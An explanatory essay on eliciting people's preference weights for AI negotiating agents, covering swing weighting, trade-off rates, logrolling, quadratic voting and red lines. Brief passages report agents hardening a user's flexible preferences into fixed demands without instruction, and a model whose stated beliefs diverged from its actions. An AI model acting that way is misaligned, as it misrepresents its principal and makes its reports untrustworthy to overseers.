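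Von Nitzsch and Weber found that a regression procedure, which also estimates weights from judgments of whole options, reduced the range bias but did not remove it. The main drawback of estimating weights this way is that it takes many questions. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate each person's weights from how they had scored AI answers, but the median person had only six conversations, too few to do it well. Adding personal information improved their predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11.

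A person has to answer fewer questions if the questions are chosen well. Suppose that all sets of three weights that add up to 1 are equally likely at first. If Ana prefers the daily bus alone to full library opening and free parking together, the bus must weigh more than 0.5, which rules out three quarters of the possibilities. *Decisive*, by Jain, Mulay and colleagues, describes a way to pick each trade-off question based on the earlier answers. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) needed about 40 choices per person to learn how people weigh goals such as fewer deaths on the waiting list against better survival after surgery. That number is reasonable for a national transplant policy but probably too high for a town panel.

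### Scoring an outcome against an ideal budget

When the decision is how to divide money, it is tempting to skip the weights and ask the person for an ideal budget. Anthis and colleagues did this in their experiments on AI safety spending, and scored the group's final budget by how close it came to the person's own:

similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the percentage the person would give to item i, and gᵢ is the percentage the group gives it. The sum is halved because it counts every misplaced pound twice, once in the item that has too little and once in the item that has too much. The score is the share of the money that went where the person wanted it.

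Suppose Ana's panel has a fund to divide among four services:

| | Ana's ideal | Budget A | Budget B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus line | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Library | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Cycle lane | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Park | 10% | 20% | 20% |

For budget A, the differences are 20, 0, 10 and 10. They add up to 40, half of that is 20, and the score is 80. For budget B, they are 0, 20, 10 and 10, so the score is also 80.

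But the bus company won't run the line for less than half the fund, so budget A buys no bus. Suppose a running bus is worth 60 points to Ana. The library is worth 24 if it gets at least 30% of the fund, and proportionally less if it gets less. The cycle lane and the park are worth 8 each, and 10% is enough for either. The measure treats the two budgets as equally good, but budget A is worth 0 + 24 + 8 + 8 = 40 to her and budget B is worth 60 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 84.

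Ana's ideal budget doesn't show how much she cares about each issue either, because it also depends on what things cost. If the bus needed only a tenth of the fund, she might give it 10% and still care about it most. Her ideal budget can also change. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants' own budgets changed by about 14 to 15 percentage points on average after they took part in a discussion or an agent took part for them.

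The measure is still useful for comparing how much influence different agents have over a budget, because it needs only one answer from each person. To judge how well an agent served Ana, the panel would also need to know about thresholds like the bus company's, or ask her to rate a few of the budgets it might adopt.

### Can a language model work out the weights?

A language model can guess the weights from Ana's description of what she wants, so she doesn't have to answer all these questions. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025), a model reads a user's description and assigns a weight to each numerical feature, such as price or battery life. A program then multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and picks the product with the best total.

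Results so far give little reason to trust weights that a model states directly. In *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026) had a model interview simulated flat-hunters and used its conclusions as the starting point for a series of choices between flats. When the model stated the weights itself, the system ordered 49% of pairs of flats correctly, which is about chance. A fixed set of weights, used for everyone without an interview, reached 61%, perhaps because nearly all the simulated users wanted low rent. A version in which the model only ranked the features, and a formula drew random weights that tended to be larger for higher-ranked features, also reached 61%.

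The numbers also depend on how the researcher puts the question. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, flats and hotel rooms. If a model estimates that the person would pay at most $300 for one room and $360 for another, it should value the second room at $60 more when it compares the two directly, but the models often gave a different figure. Even the best-fitting set of values missed the models' answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and flats, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model, its answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers. People contradict themselves too, and the study collected no human answers, so it doesn't show whether the models are less consistent than the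 people they represent.

Sometimes a conversation doesn't contain the information needed to tell how much each issue matters to the person. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas that set one value against another, and GPT-5 predicted their answers. It was right 40.0% of the time with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always guessing the most common answer was right 40.7% of the time.

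For 85% of the errors on the multiple-choice dilemmas, a second model found nothing in the transcript that favored the person's choice over the alternatives, so a stronger predictor wouldn't fix those errors. The interviews helped GPT-5 guess people's personality types, though, perhaps because the questions covered broad areas of life and personal stories. Ana's agent would need to ask about buses and libraries, and preferably about choices between them.

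Models do better when people are talking about the issues themselves. Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, used conversations in which pairs of people bargained over food, water and firewood for a camping trip. The researchers who collected the conversations had assigned each person an order of priority, so the right answer was known. A prompted model with 70 billion parameters recovered the full order 37% of the time and the top issue 63% of the time, compared with 17% and 33% for guessing. A much smaller model with extra training on such conversations reached 54% and 76%. Even a correct order does not determine how much weight the person gives each issue, as Ana and Carla showed.

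People's actions can add to what an agent learns from their words. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) combines negotiators' numerical offers with their remarks, which worked better than using the offers alone or asking a model to infer the preferences directly. The method assumes that negotiators speak sincerely, which is more reasonable when Ana talks to her own agent than when rivals negotiate. Specific requests may also help. In Chen and colleagues' data, people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, whereas their general priorities didn't predict this. But when Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models participants' choices and written explanations, none of the models predicted further choices more accurately than the simple weighted sum.

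### Who decides what the numbers are

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that people can give informed consent to a decision procedure only if they understand its rules. This objection would apply even to a model that inferred Ana's weights correctly. Voters decide for themselves how their preferences become numbers, under a rule that everyone can see. A language model turns what people have said into values by a process that is very hard to interpret, so nobody can check whether it treated them equally. They conclude that such systems can help a group understand itself but should not make binding decisions.

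A ballot gives Ana less control than this objection suggests, because she can't express how much she cares with one vote. But she does know exactly what her vote will do. With swing weighting, she still knows what her input will do and can also express how much she cares, because she supplies every number herself. The objection is strongest against weights that a model infers from casual conversation and never shows her.

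An agent can show a person the weights it has inferred and let her correct them. Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *GUIDE*. It keeps 200 candidate sets of weights and updates the probability of each one after every answer. A language model turns the user's free-form remarks into evidence about each weight, but the weights stay in a separate record that people can inspect and edit. Tiwari and colleagues tested the system on simulated investors, so it is unknown whether real users would notice a wrong weight.

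Showing the weights also helps only if the agent acts on them. Revel and Pénigaud accept that an explicit table of preferences could help explain a result, but they doubt a model's explanations of its own output, because models readily produce plausible reasons. Cui and Lin's smaller model reported its beliefs about the other side's priorities at every turn. Its top guess was right in 116 of the 181 decisions they examined, but in 67 of those 116 it did not take the action that followed from its reported beliefs. Another version prevented this mismatch by calculating its offers directly from the beliefs. Ana's agent could likewise use her corrected weights to calculate the value of each package.

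Ana must also be able to spot a mistake in the agent's weights. Showing her "library: 0.3" encourages her to judge the library's importance in general, as people did in Fischer's experiments when they ignored the ranges of possible outcomes. She would find it easier to correct a statement of what the weight implies, such as "I would let the library shut at weekends if that got you a daily bus instead of none."

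## What the person would give up, and for what

An agent bargaining for Ana must constantly decide which trades to offer and which to accept, such as letting the library shut in return for a daily bus. To do this it needs to know her *tradeoff willingness*, which is how much she would give up on one issue to gain a given amount on another.

When the additive model holds and every unit of an issue is worth the same, the weights determine this rate. Suppose the library could open for up to 12 hours over a weekend. Its weight is 0.3, so each hour is worth 0.3 ÷ 12 = 0.025 to Ana. Parking has a weight of 0.1 and costs between nothing and £4 a day, so each pound is worth 0.1 ÷ 4 = 0.025. Ana would therefore accept another £1 on the parking charge for another hour at the library. In general:

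rate of exchange = (wᵢ / Rᵢ) ÷ (wⱼ / Rⱼ)

R is again the distance between an issue's worst and best outcomes. The result is how many units of issue j Ana would give up for one more unit of issue i.

### Where the weights are not enough

Most people value the first few hours of a service more than the last few. Suppose the first three hours at the library give Ana half of its total value, and the other nine the rest. The weight is still 0.3, but each of the first three hours is now worth £2 on the parking charge and each of the others only about 67p. If the library currently opens for three hours, Ana would pay 67p for a fourth but would want £2 off the charge to give up the third. An agent that used the average rate of £1 an hour would pay too much for the extra hour and ask too little for the lost one.

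For curved values like these, the agent needs the rate at the current package:

rate of exchange = wᵢvᵢ′(xᵢ) ÷ wⱼvⱼ′(xⱼ)

The term vᵢ′(xᵢ) is how much Ana's score on issue i changes per unit, starting from the outcome xᵢ. Thresholds make it change abruptly. If Ana works until one o'clock on Saturdays, a library that shuts at one is useless to her that day, and the hour from one to two may be worth more to her than all the earlier hours together.

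The rate may also depend on a third issue, or on the other half of the trade, as with Sunday opening and the Sunday bus. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) offers a compact way to record such links. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, is a diagram with an arrow from one issue to another wherever the person's preference on the second depends on the first. Each issue has a table showing what the person prefers for each outcome on the issues that point to it, all else being equal.

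Suppose the library can open on only one day of the weekend. Ana's net then has one arrow, from the bus to the library:

| Issue | If | Ana prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | In every case | Daily to weekdays only |
| Library | The bus runs daily | Sunday to Saturday |
| Library | The bus runs on weekdays only | Saturday to Sunday, because a neighbour can drive her |

These three answers rank all four packages:

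daily bus, Sunday > daily bus, Saturday > weekday bus, Saturday > weekday bus, Sunday

The first and last steps come from the library preferences. The middle step comes from the bus preference, with the library open on Saturday in both packages. Ana's answers therefore imply that she prefers a daily bus with the less convenient library day to a weekday bus with the more convenient one. Boutilier and colleagues found the same pattern in their example of choosing soup and wine, and called it somewhat surprising that the issue at the start of the arrow takes priority. Ana may not have realised this, so her agent should ask her about the middle comparison.

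A longer chain of preferences can leave some options unranked against each other. In another of their examples, a diner prefers meat to fish as a main course but doesn't want fish twice, and wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. Two rankings of the eight possible dinners fit these preferences. They differ on whether a meat dinner with the wrong soup and wine is better than a fish dinner with the right ones.

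A CP-net is most useful when the panel has already settled part of the package. If the bus will run on weekdays only, Ana's agent can tell from the net that it should ask for Saturday opening. But the net contains no amounts, so it can't show whether Ana would rather have a daily bus with a £4 parking charge or a weekday bus with free parking.

### Trading the bus for the parking fee

Suppose two decisions remain, whether to run the bus line and whether to charge £10 a day for parking. The bus line is worth 60 points to Ana, and avoiding the fee is worth 25. (A £4 charge had a weight of 0.1, so at the same rate a £10 charge has a weight of 0.25.) Carla used to support the bus line but has learned that it would pass her bedroom window, so stopping it is worth 20 points to her. The parking fee is worth 50 to her because commuters' cars fill her street.

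They could split the difference on both issues, with half the bus service and a £5 fee, each worth half as much as the full version. They could also trade:

| Outcome | Ana | Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Bus line, no fee | 85 | 0 |
| No bus line, fee | 0 | 70 |
| Half of each | 42.5 | 35 |
| **Bus line and fee** | **60** | **50** |
| No bus line and no fee | 25 | 20 |

If Ana concedes the fee and Carla concedes the bus line, both do better than by splitting the difference on both issues. This trade, called logrolling, works because their rates of exchange differ. The bus line matters 2.4 times as much as the fee to Ana (60 ÷ 25) and 0.4 times as much to Carla (20 ÷ 50). If Carla's ratio were also 2.4, with stopping the bus worth 48 points to her and the fee 20, the trade would give her 20 points and splitting would give her 34, so she would refuse. Each woman compares the outcomes on her own scale,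 so nobody has to decide whether one of Ana's points equals one of Carla's.

Vote predictions would show only that Ana and Carla disagree on both the bus line and the fee. The same votes would fit two people with the opposite priorities, for whom the best trade is no bus line and no fee. If an agent with only the votes tossed a coin to choose which trade to propose, Ana would get 60 half the time and 25 the other half. That averages 42.5, the same as she gets by splitting, so the whole benefit of trading comes from knowing which issue each person cares about more.

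The trade may not suit everyone. A neighbour who drives to work and never takes the bus would have to pay the fee and get nothing in return. Two agents who find a good bargain for their principals have no reason to consider the neighbour's loss unless the principals care about it.

### Why negotiators miss such trades

People often miss trades like this one. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most negotiators begin by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, call this assumption the fixed-pie error. Ana would make this error if she assumed that the bus line mattered as much to Carla as to her, so that every gain for one was an equal loss for the other.

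Many negotiators correct the error as they talk. Thompson and Hastie found that most of this learning happened in the first few minutes, and that people who learned early earned more than those who learned late. In their companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, the same error showed up in people's numerical estimates, their ratings and what they said while thinking aloud. Those who overlooked the possible joint gains did worse.

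A separate error is to miss an issue on which both sides want the same thing. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments in which people with compatible interests settled for an outcome worse for both than another they could easily have had. Some did so even after realising that their interests were compatible. Thompson and Hastie found that this error seemed to be unrelated to the fixed-pie error, and vote prediction helps only with this one. If Ana and Carla both want the library open on Saturdays, accurate predictions for both would reveal it, but they wouldn't reveal the trade between the bus line and the fee.

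According to Thompson and Loewenstein, people tend to value a concession less because an opponent made it. An agent can avoid this bias by calculating what the concession is worth at Ana's own rates, but Ana might still undervalue a good settlement and be disappointed when she reads it.

In *Getting to Yes*, a popular handbook on negotiation, Fisher and Ury advise people to focus on interests rather than positions. A position is what someone demands, and an interest is the reason they want it. *Six Guidelines for “Getting to Yes”*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, gives the example of a homeowner who says "I won't allow development" because they are worried about noise, the character of the neighbourhood or the value of the house, each of which suggests a different compromise.

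Predicting a person's vote means predicting their position. Carla's position is that the bus line should not run, and her interest is a quiet bedroom. If the bus took the next street, her 20-point loss might disappear, and she could accept the bus line without wanting anything in return. An agent with only the numbers would have missed this, because nobody had scored the other route. An agent that knows the reasons behind its principal's numbers can estimate the value of new options and check the estimate with the principal.

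### Learning from offers

Negotiators also reveal their priorities through the offers they make. If Carla offers to accept the bus line in return for a parking fee of £10 rather than £5, Ana's agent learns that the fee matters more to Carla than the bus line. If Carla had said only that she wanted the higher fee, the agent would have learned just her position on that issue.

*Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021) combined data on 1,728 pairs of negotiators from 42 samples. Pairs who made more package offers tended to get more total value from the deal (a correlation of 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1), while those who made more single-issue offers tended to get less (−0.23). The result for package offers held up when the researchers allowed for how much the negotiators told each other and how competitively they behaved, but the result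 for single-issue offers became too weak to distinguish from zero.

These correlations don't prove that package offers caused the gains, since people who already see a good trade are more likely to propose a package. But Yao and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers made some negotiators discuss one issue at a time, and those negotiators did worse. An agent built around separate predictions for each issue could easily end up negotiating that way too.

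Knowing Ana's rates allows an agent to make several offers at once without cost to her. At the constant rate of £1 an hour, these three packages are equally good for her:

- 12 library hours and a £4 parking charge
- 10 hours and a £2 charge
- 8 hours and free parking

The agent can offer all three and let the other members choose. Their choice shows what they care about, and Ana gets the same value whichever they pick. The offers reveal something about her rate of exchange, but not the worst deal she would accept. Yao and colleagues found package offers promising for people who don't trust each other enough to discuss their priorities openly. They also suggest that making such offers helps negotiators discover their own priorities. Ana would miss this benefit if her agent did all the bargaining and never showed her the offers.

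### How many choices an agent needs to ask about

An agent can measure a rate of exchange by asking its principal to choose between packages, changing one amount each time. Suppose Ana can have a weekday bus with free parking, and the agent wants to know what daily charge she would accept to get weekend buses as well. It already knows £8 is too much. It asks about £4, then £6, then £7, and she accepts each, so her limit is between £7 and £8. This fits the £7.20 implied by her table (0.18 ÷ 0.025).

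Each answer halves the remaining range, so three questions narrow an £8 range to £1. If all the values are linear, an agent can measure every other issue against parking in the same way. Five issues then take four searches, or about a dozen questions. Curved values take more questions, because the agent must measure the rate at several points. A mistaken answer can send the search into the wrong half of the range, so the agent should repeat an early question in a different form.

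A complete ranking of packages takes more work. Maclagan, in *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, counted additive rankings for up to seven items. Since each choice has two possible answers, k choices can distinguish at most 2ᵏ rankings, which gives these minimums:

| Issues | Rankings that fit the same votes | Fewest choices that could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 336 | 9 |
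| 5 | 61,920 | 16 |
| 6 | 89,414,640 | 27 |
| 7 | about 1.08 trillion | 40 |

Asking someone 16 questions before an important meeting is reasonable, but asking 40 may not be. An agent seldom needs the whole ranking. If the panel can afford only five packages, four choices are enough to find Ana's favourite, even if she doesn't value each package as the sum of its parts. But the agent will know little about how much she would like a sixth package that someone proposes during the meeting.

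### Models that measure distance from an ideal

A model needs far fewer questions if it assumes that each person has an *ideal point*. It places every package and the person's ideal on the same map, and assumes that the person prefers whichever package is nearer to that ideal.

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) shows how many questions this saves. If an agent makes no assumptions about a person's preferences, it must ask for at least 525 pairwise choices to find their full ranking of 100 packages. On a two-dimensional map, only about 12 million rankings are possible, so the minimum falls to 24. With the paper's method, the agent asks about a pair only if the map and earlier answers leave the result open. The average number of questions then grows in proportion to d log n, for n packages in d dimensions. If the agent picks pairs at random, it has to ask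 about nearly all 4,950 pairs.

The saving depends on the agent having the right map, which Jamieson and Nowak assume it does. The map's scale implies tradeoffs that nobody asked the person about. Suppose one axis runs from no bus line (0) to a full one (1), and the other from no parking fee (0) to the full fee (1). Ana's ideal is at (1, 0) and Carla's is at (0, 1). The trade they should make, at (1, 1), is a straight-line distance of 1 from each ideal, and so is the reverse trade, at (0, 0). Splitting both issues, at (0.5, 0.5), is only 0.71 away. The model therefore wrongly predicts that each woman would rather split than trade.

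Anthis and colleagues scored budgets by adding up the distance on each issue. By that measure, all three outcomes are 1 away from each ideal. Multiplying each distance by the issue's weight gives the right order, but the agent must first learn the weights.

The same difficulty affects models of written text. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, describe a mediator that proposes compromise drafts of a document, such as a community's constitution. Each participant has an ideal document and, in the simplest version, accepts any draft that is closer to that ideal than the status quo is. The system uses a language tool to turn each text into a list of numbers and measures the distance between the lists, so it can compare drafts that nobody has scored. But changing "free parking" to "paid parking" may change these numbers only a little, and Ana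 may care more about that change than about a page of other edits.

The assumptions in other models are more explicit. In *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi et al., 2026), simulated legislators who represent a district give its interests a weight of 0.7 and their party's position a weight of 0.3. *PoliticalSim* describes these weights as modelling assumptions. They are reasonable in a simulation, where a researcher can change them and run it again, but a real legislator might object to them.

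*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) measures how well a person does by counting the decisions that the person approves. Its rules aim to stop a fixed majority of 51% from winning every vote, so that a group of 40% whose members always agree would get its way on about 40% of the decisions. But the count treats all decisions as equally important, so Ana's group could get its full share in decisions about park benches and lose on the bus line, even if the bus line matters more to them.

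### Speed, risk, fairness and goodwill

A package may also have features that are not on the panel's agenda. Ana might accept a slightly worse timetable if the bus started in spring rather than autumn. Another month of bargaining makes almost no difference to an agent, but it leaves Ana without a bus for that month. Her agent can treat delay as one more issue and ask what she would give up to avoid it.

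The agent has to ask about risk separately. A guaranteed weekday bus is worth 42 points to Ana, 0.7 of the value of the full bus line. A 75% chance of the full line is worth 45 points on average, but she may still prefer the guaranteed weekday bus because she can't manage without a bus. Her earlier answers don't show how she feels about gambles, because they were all about certain outcomes. Boutilier and colleagues left risk out of their model to keep it simple. An agent that bargains hard takes risks with the principal's deal, so it has to take her attitude to risk into account.

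Ana may also care about what happens to other people. She might accept a higher parking charge if carers were exempt, even though the exemption wouldn't benefit her. The agent must not count this concern twice, because her weight for the bus line already includes its value to neighbours who can't drive.

She also has to live next to these people and meet them on next year's panel. She might give up a few points to avoid leaving Carla resentful, but an agent given only this year's table would never do so. Fisher and Ury list the relationship, precedent, reputation and the distant future among the things one side may value more than the other. Such differences can make a deal easier. If Carla mainly fears setting a precedent and Ana mainly wants a bus this year, a one-year trial might satisfy both.

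### The temptation to exaggerate

Once the strength of a preference affects the result, people have a reason to overstate it. Suppose the panel asks everyone to report their points and picks the package with the highest total. If Ana and Carla are honest, the bus line wins by 60 to 20 and the fee by 50 to 25, so both get the good trade.

Suppose Ana claims that avoiding the fee is worth 80 points. The fee loses by 80 to 50, and she gets everything she wants, worth 85 to her. Carla could likewise claim that stopping the bus is worth 90, which beats Ana's 60. If both exaggerate, there is no bus line and no fee. Ana gets 25 and Carla gets 20, much less than if both had told the truth.

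Private bargaining has a similar problem. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (2024) points out that voters who must state their preferences have a reason to lie to look more attractive as trading partners. Ana could pretend to care about the park benches, then give them up in return for something she wants.

An agent can reduce part of this problem by using Ana's answers only to judge packages and deciding separately what to tell the panel. Ana then has no reason to mislead it. If the agent instead passes her numbers directly to a rule that adds them up, she has the same reason to exaggerate to the agent as to the panel. This does not settle what an agent should do if its principal tells it to exaggerate.

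*Quadratic voting* discourages exaggeration by making each extra vote on an issue cost more than the last. A person who casts x votes pays x², so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. The reason for the square is easiest to see when people pay with money. Suppose winning is worth u to a voter and each extra vote has a probability p of changing the result. The next vote is worth pu to her and costs about 2x, so she stops buying when the two are equal:

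2x = pu, so x = pu / 2

Someone who cares twice as much therefore buys twice as many votes. With a cubic price, someone would have to care four times as much to buy twice as many votes. With a flat price per vote, a voter would either buy none or spend all she could.

*Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) shows that charging voters the square of the number of votes they cast is the only pricing rule that makes votes proportional to how much voters value the outcome, provided that every voter has the same chance of changing the result. It also shows that this condition fails when voters respond to one another strategically. The rule still becomes efficient as the number of voters grows, but that offers little reassurance to a panel of ten people.

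Paying with money also gives richer residents more influence. In Georgescu, Fox and colleagues' *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024), everyone gets the same number of credits instead. Suppose Ana and Carla each have 169 credits for the two issues. If Ana thinks an extra vote is equally likely to change either result, she should divide her votes in the ratio 60 to 25. She casts 12 votes for the bus line and 5 against the fee, which uses 144 + 25 = 169 credits. Carla's best whole-number split is 5 votes against the bus line and 12 for the fee. Both proposals pass by 12 to 5, so the vote produces the good trade without bargaining.

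Ana couldn't win both issues even if she knew how Carla would vote, because she would need 6 votes on one and 13 on the other, which would cost 205 credits. But if there were a third issue, she could cast only 6 votes for the bus line, which would free 108 credits for the third issue. Her votes would then reflect what she expected Carla to do as well as what she wanted. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) compares this rule with cumulative voting, in which each vote costs one coin. Under cumulative voting, if Ana's votes had the same chance of mattering on both issues, she would do best to put every coin on the bus line, and nobody would learn how much she disliked the fee.

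Georgescu and colleagues regard collusion as the most worrying weakness. One person needs 144 credits to cast twelve votes, but four friends can cast three each for a total of 36. People may also abstain if they care little and know that someone else cares a lot. When more than two outcomes compete, such as three possible bus routes, a voter may do better by giving another route more votes than her favourite. Equal credits also measure only how much a person cares about each issue relative to her other issues, not whether she cares more than her neighbours do.

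*Storable votes* are a simpler system in which everyone gets one vote per decision and can save it for a later one. Casting an extra vote now means having one fewer later. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* describes shifting votes between issues like this as trading with oneself. If Ana skipped the parking decision and cast two votes for the bus line, and Carla did the reverse, both proposals would pass by two votes to none.

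With only two votes, though, Ana can't show whether she cares about the bus line slightly more than the fee or ten times as much. She also has to guess what will come up later, which gives some power to whoever sets the order of the agenda. If she saves a vote for a decision that the panel then cancels, she has wasted it.

Both rules require an agent to know more than its principal's position on each issue. If Ana's and Carla's agents knew only that, each might divide the 169 credits evenly and cast nine votes on each issue. Both issues would then tie, and the panel would be no closer to finding the trade. The rules also assume that a person would accept any outcome in exchange for enough of something else. A resident who would never accept a particular term could spend every credit voting against it and still lose.

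## Red lines and how they differ from strong preferences

Suppose a data company offers to pay for some of the town's services if the town sells it records of where each bus passenger travels. For Ana this is a red line, so it limits which packages her agent may accept at all. The agent should therefore look for the forbidden term before it works out what a package is worth:

choose the package x in A with the highest u(x)

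Here A is the set of packages that contain nothing Ana has ruled out, and u(x) is the value of package x, as before. Before computing u(x), the agent discards any package that includes the sale of records, so the sale needs no weight in u(x).

### Why a very large weight is not a red line

A developer might prefer to use a single score and count a sale of records as a very large loss. Suppose the agent subtracts 150 points for a sale on a 100-point scale. Even a package with the best outcome on all three issues is then worth 100 − 150 = −50. The agent refuses it because the services Ana keeps if the talks fail are worth 25.

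The company now adds a swimming pool, worth 50 points to Ana, and a clinic, worth 40. The package is worth 190 − 150 = 40 points, which is more than 25, so the agent accepts. A bigger loss only means that the company must offer more. If a sale takes away a million points and each extra benefit adds 10, the company must offer about 100,000 extra benefits.

Nobody will offer a town panel that many. As long as the agenda stays fixed, a large enough weight gives the same answers as a red line. With only the three original issues, any loss above 75 points would be enough. But agendas grow during a negotiation, as this one did. A weight also allows the agent to accept small risks. A 5% chance of a sale counts as a loss of 0.05 × 150 = 7.5 points, so the agent would accept that chance in return for free parking, worth 10 points, without asking Ana.

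No offer can outweigh an infinite loss, but any chance of one, however small, is also infinitely bad. Every ticketing system might leak, so Ana could never accept a bus. Two packages that both include a sale of records would also tie, even if one sale covered ten people and the other covered everyone. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is coherent. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, point out that if one resident in a survey puts an infinite value on a forest, the town's average is infinite whatever everyone else says.

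### Constraints, priorities and thresholds

"Never" can mean several things, and they lead to different choices. Suppose the company makes two offers:

| Package | People whose records the company gets | Value of the services to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| This year's services | 0 | 25 |
| Small offer | 10 | 70 |
| Full offer | 1,000 | 100 |

Under a *hard constraint*, the agent rejects both offers and Ana keeps this year's services. This becomes difficult when every option crosses the line. Suppose the town's parking contractor already sells the records of 20 drivers, and either offer would end that contract. Keeping this year's services now also involves a sale, so A is empty and the agent can't use the constraint to choose. If the constraint covers only what the agent agrees to, the agent can still refuse both offers, but then the contractor keeps selling 20 people's records because the agent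 wouldn't agree to the sale of ten.

Under *lexical priority*, the agent chooses the package that sells the fewest people's records, and it compares services only to break a tie. This rule always produces an answer, which is the small offer if the parking contractor is already selling records. But even the smallest difference in records outweighs everything else. If the company offered to take nine people's records and pay for nothing, leaving Ana with no bus, no weekend library and a £4 parking charge, the agent would choose that over the small offer.

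A line with a *threshold* applies only beyond some point. Ana might let the agent bargain over the records of up to ten people and refuse anything above that. She then has to choose the number, and it is hard to see why the agent may bargain over ten people's records but never eleven. The company could also get all 1,000 people's records through a hundred small deals, so the limit has to cover the total. Baron and Leshner similarly point out that a policy of accepting a 10% chance of losing a species will almost certainly lose some species if it is applied often enough.

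### Targets, reservation values and bluffs

A negotiator who says "I can't accept that" may be describing something other than a red line. It helps to ask what would change the answer:

| | Ana's example | What would make her accept less |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Daily bus, full weekend opening, £4 charge | She can't get it, but another package still beats no deal |
| Reservation value | A package worth 0.30 | The outcome without a deal gets worse |
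| Red line | No sale of travel records | Only a change of mind about the sale itself |
| Bluff | "Ana won't pay more than £1 to park", though she would | The other side holds firm |

A reservation value applies to the package as a whole and depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the county paid for a weekday bus whatever the panel decided, no deal would be worth 0.42 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.67 on Ana's original scale. She would then turn down the package of a weekday bus, Saturday opening and a £2 charge, worth 0.62, which she would have accepted before. Her objection to selling records would stay the same.

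Bluffs are harder to recognise, because a good one looks like a red line. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that his limit is $16,000. He can bluff by telling the seller that $16,000 is his limit. Or he can make a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so his limit is real. It still isn't a red line, because he would happily pay $17,000 if the third party released him from the bet. Schelling notes that the seller might pay the third party to do so.

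Sending an agent with fixed instructions can have the same effect as the bet if the seller can see that nobody will change the instructions in time. This gives Ana a reason to invent red lines and let the panel see them. If Carla does the same and their demands conflict, neither agent can concede and there is no deal. Some agents present a user's flexible preference to the other side as a fixed constraint without being told to, which *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) calls "preference hardening". Whatever Ana's agent says in public, its private record must show which limits are real, or it will reject deals that she wants.

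### Protected and sacred values

Psychologists have studied people's genuine refusals to trade since the 1990s. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) used that term for values that people resist trading for others, especially for money. They proposed that such values are absolute rules about actions, rather than judgments of how bad the consequences would be.

Lim and Baron describe a question about buying a share in a company that does something the person objects to. If she doesn't buy the share, someone else will, at the same price. According to Baron and Leshner, people with a protected value for forests say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase makes no difference. They also tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. Lim and Baron found these features among students in Malaysia, Singapore and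 the United States, and neither posturing nor strength of feeling seemed to explain them.

If Ana's objection is of this kind, her agent should refuse to take part in the sale even if the company could get the same records elsewhere. Giving weight to the number of records sold wouldn't capture her objection, because her refusal wouldn't change that number.

People can think it wrong even to consider a trade. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a *sacred value* as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that nobody may compare it with ordinary goods. In the study, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant to save a boy or on other things, such as equipment and salaries. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 2.45 when he saved the boy and 5.41 when he spent the money on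 other things. But when he saved the boy, outrage was higher if he decided after long thought (3.43) than if he decided quickly (1.51).

The pattern reversed when the director had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. People then thought better of him if he had found the decision difficult. Their outrage was 3.18 if he had and 4.37 if he had not. Tetlock and colleagues call this a tragic tradeoff, because it sets one sacred value against another. They call the choice between Johnny and the money a taboo tradeoff. If Ana's agent asks the company what it would pay for the records, her neighbours may hold the question against her even if the agent then refuses.

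Offering people more to cross a red line can make things worse. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* with 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed the proposed compromises, but some ruled out any trade, however much it would benefit their people. These "moral absolutists" made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

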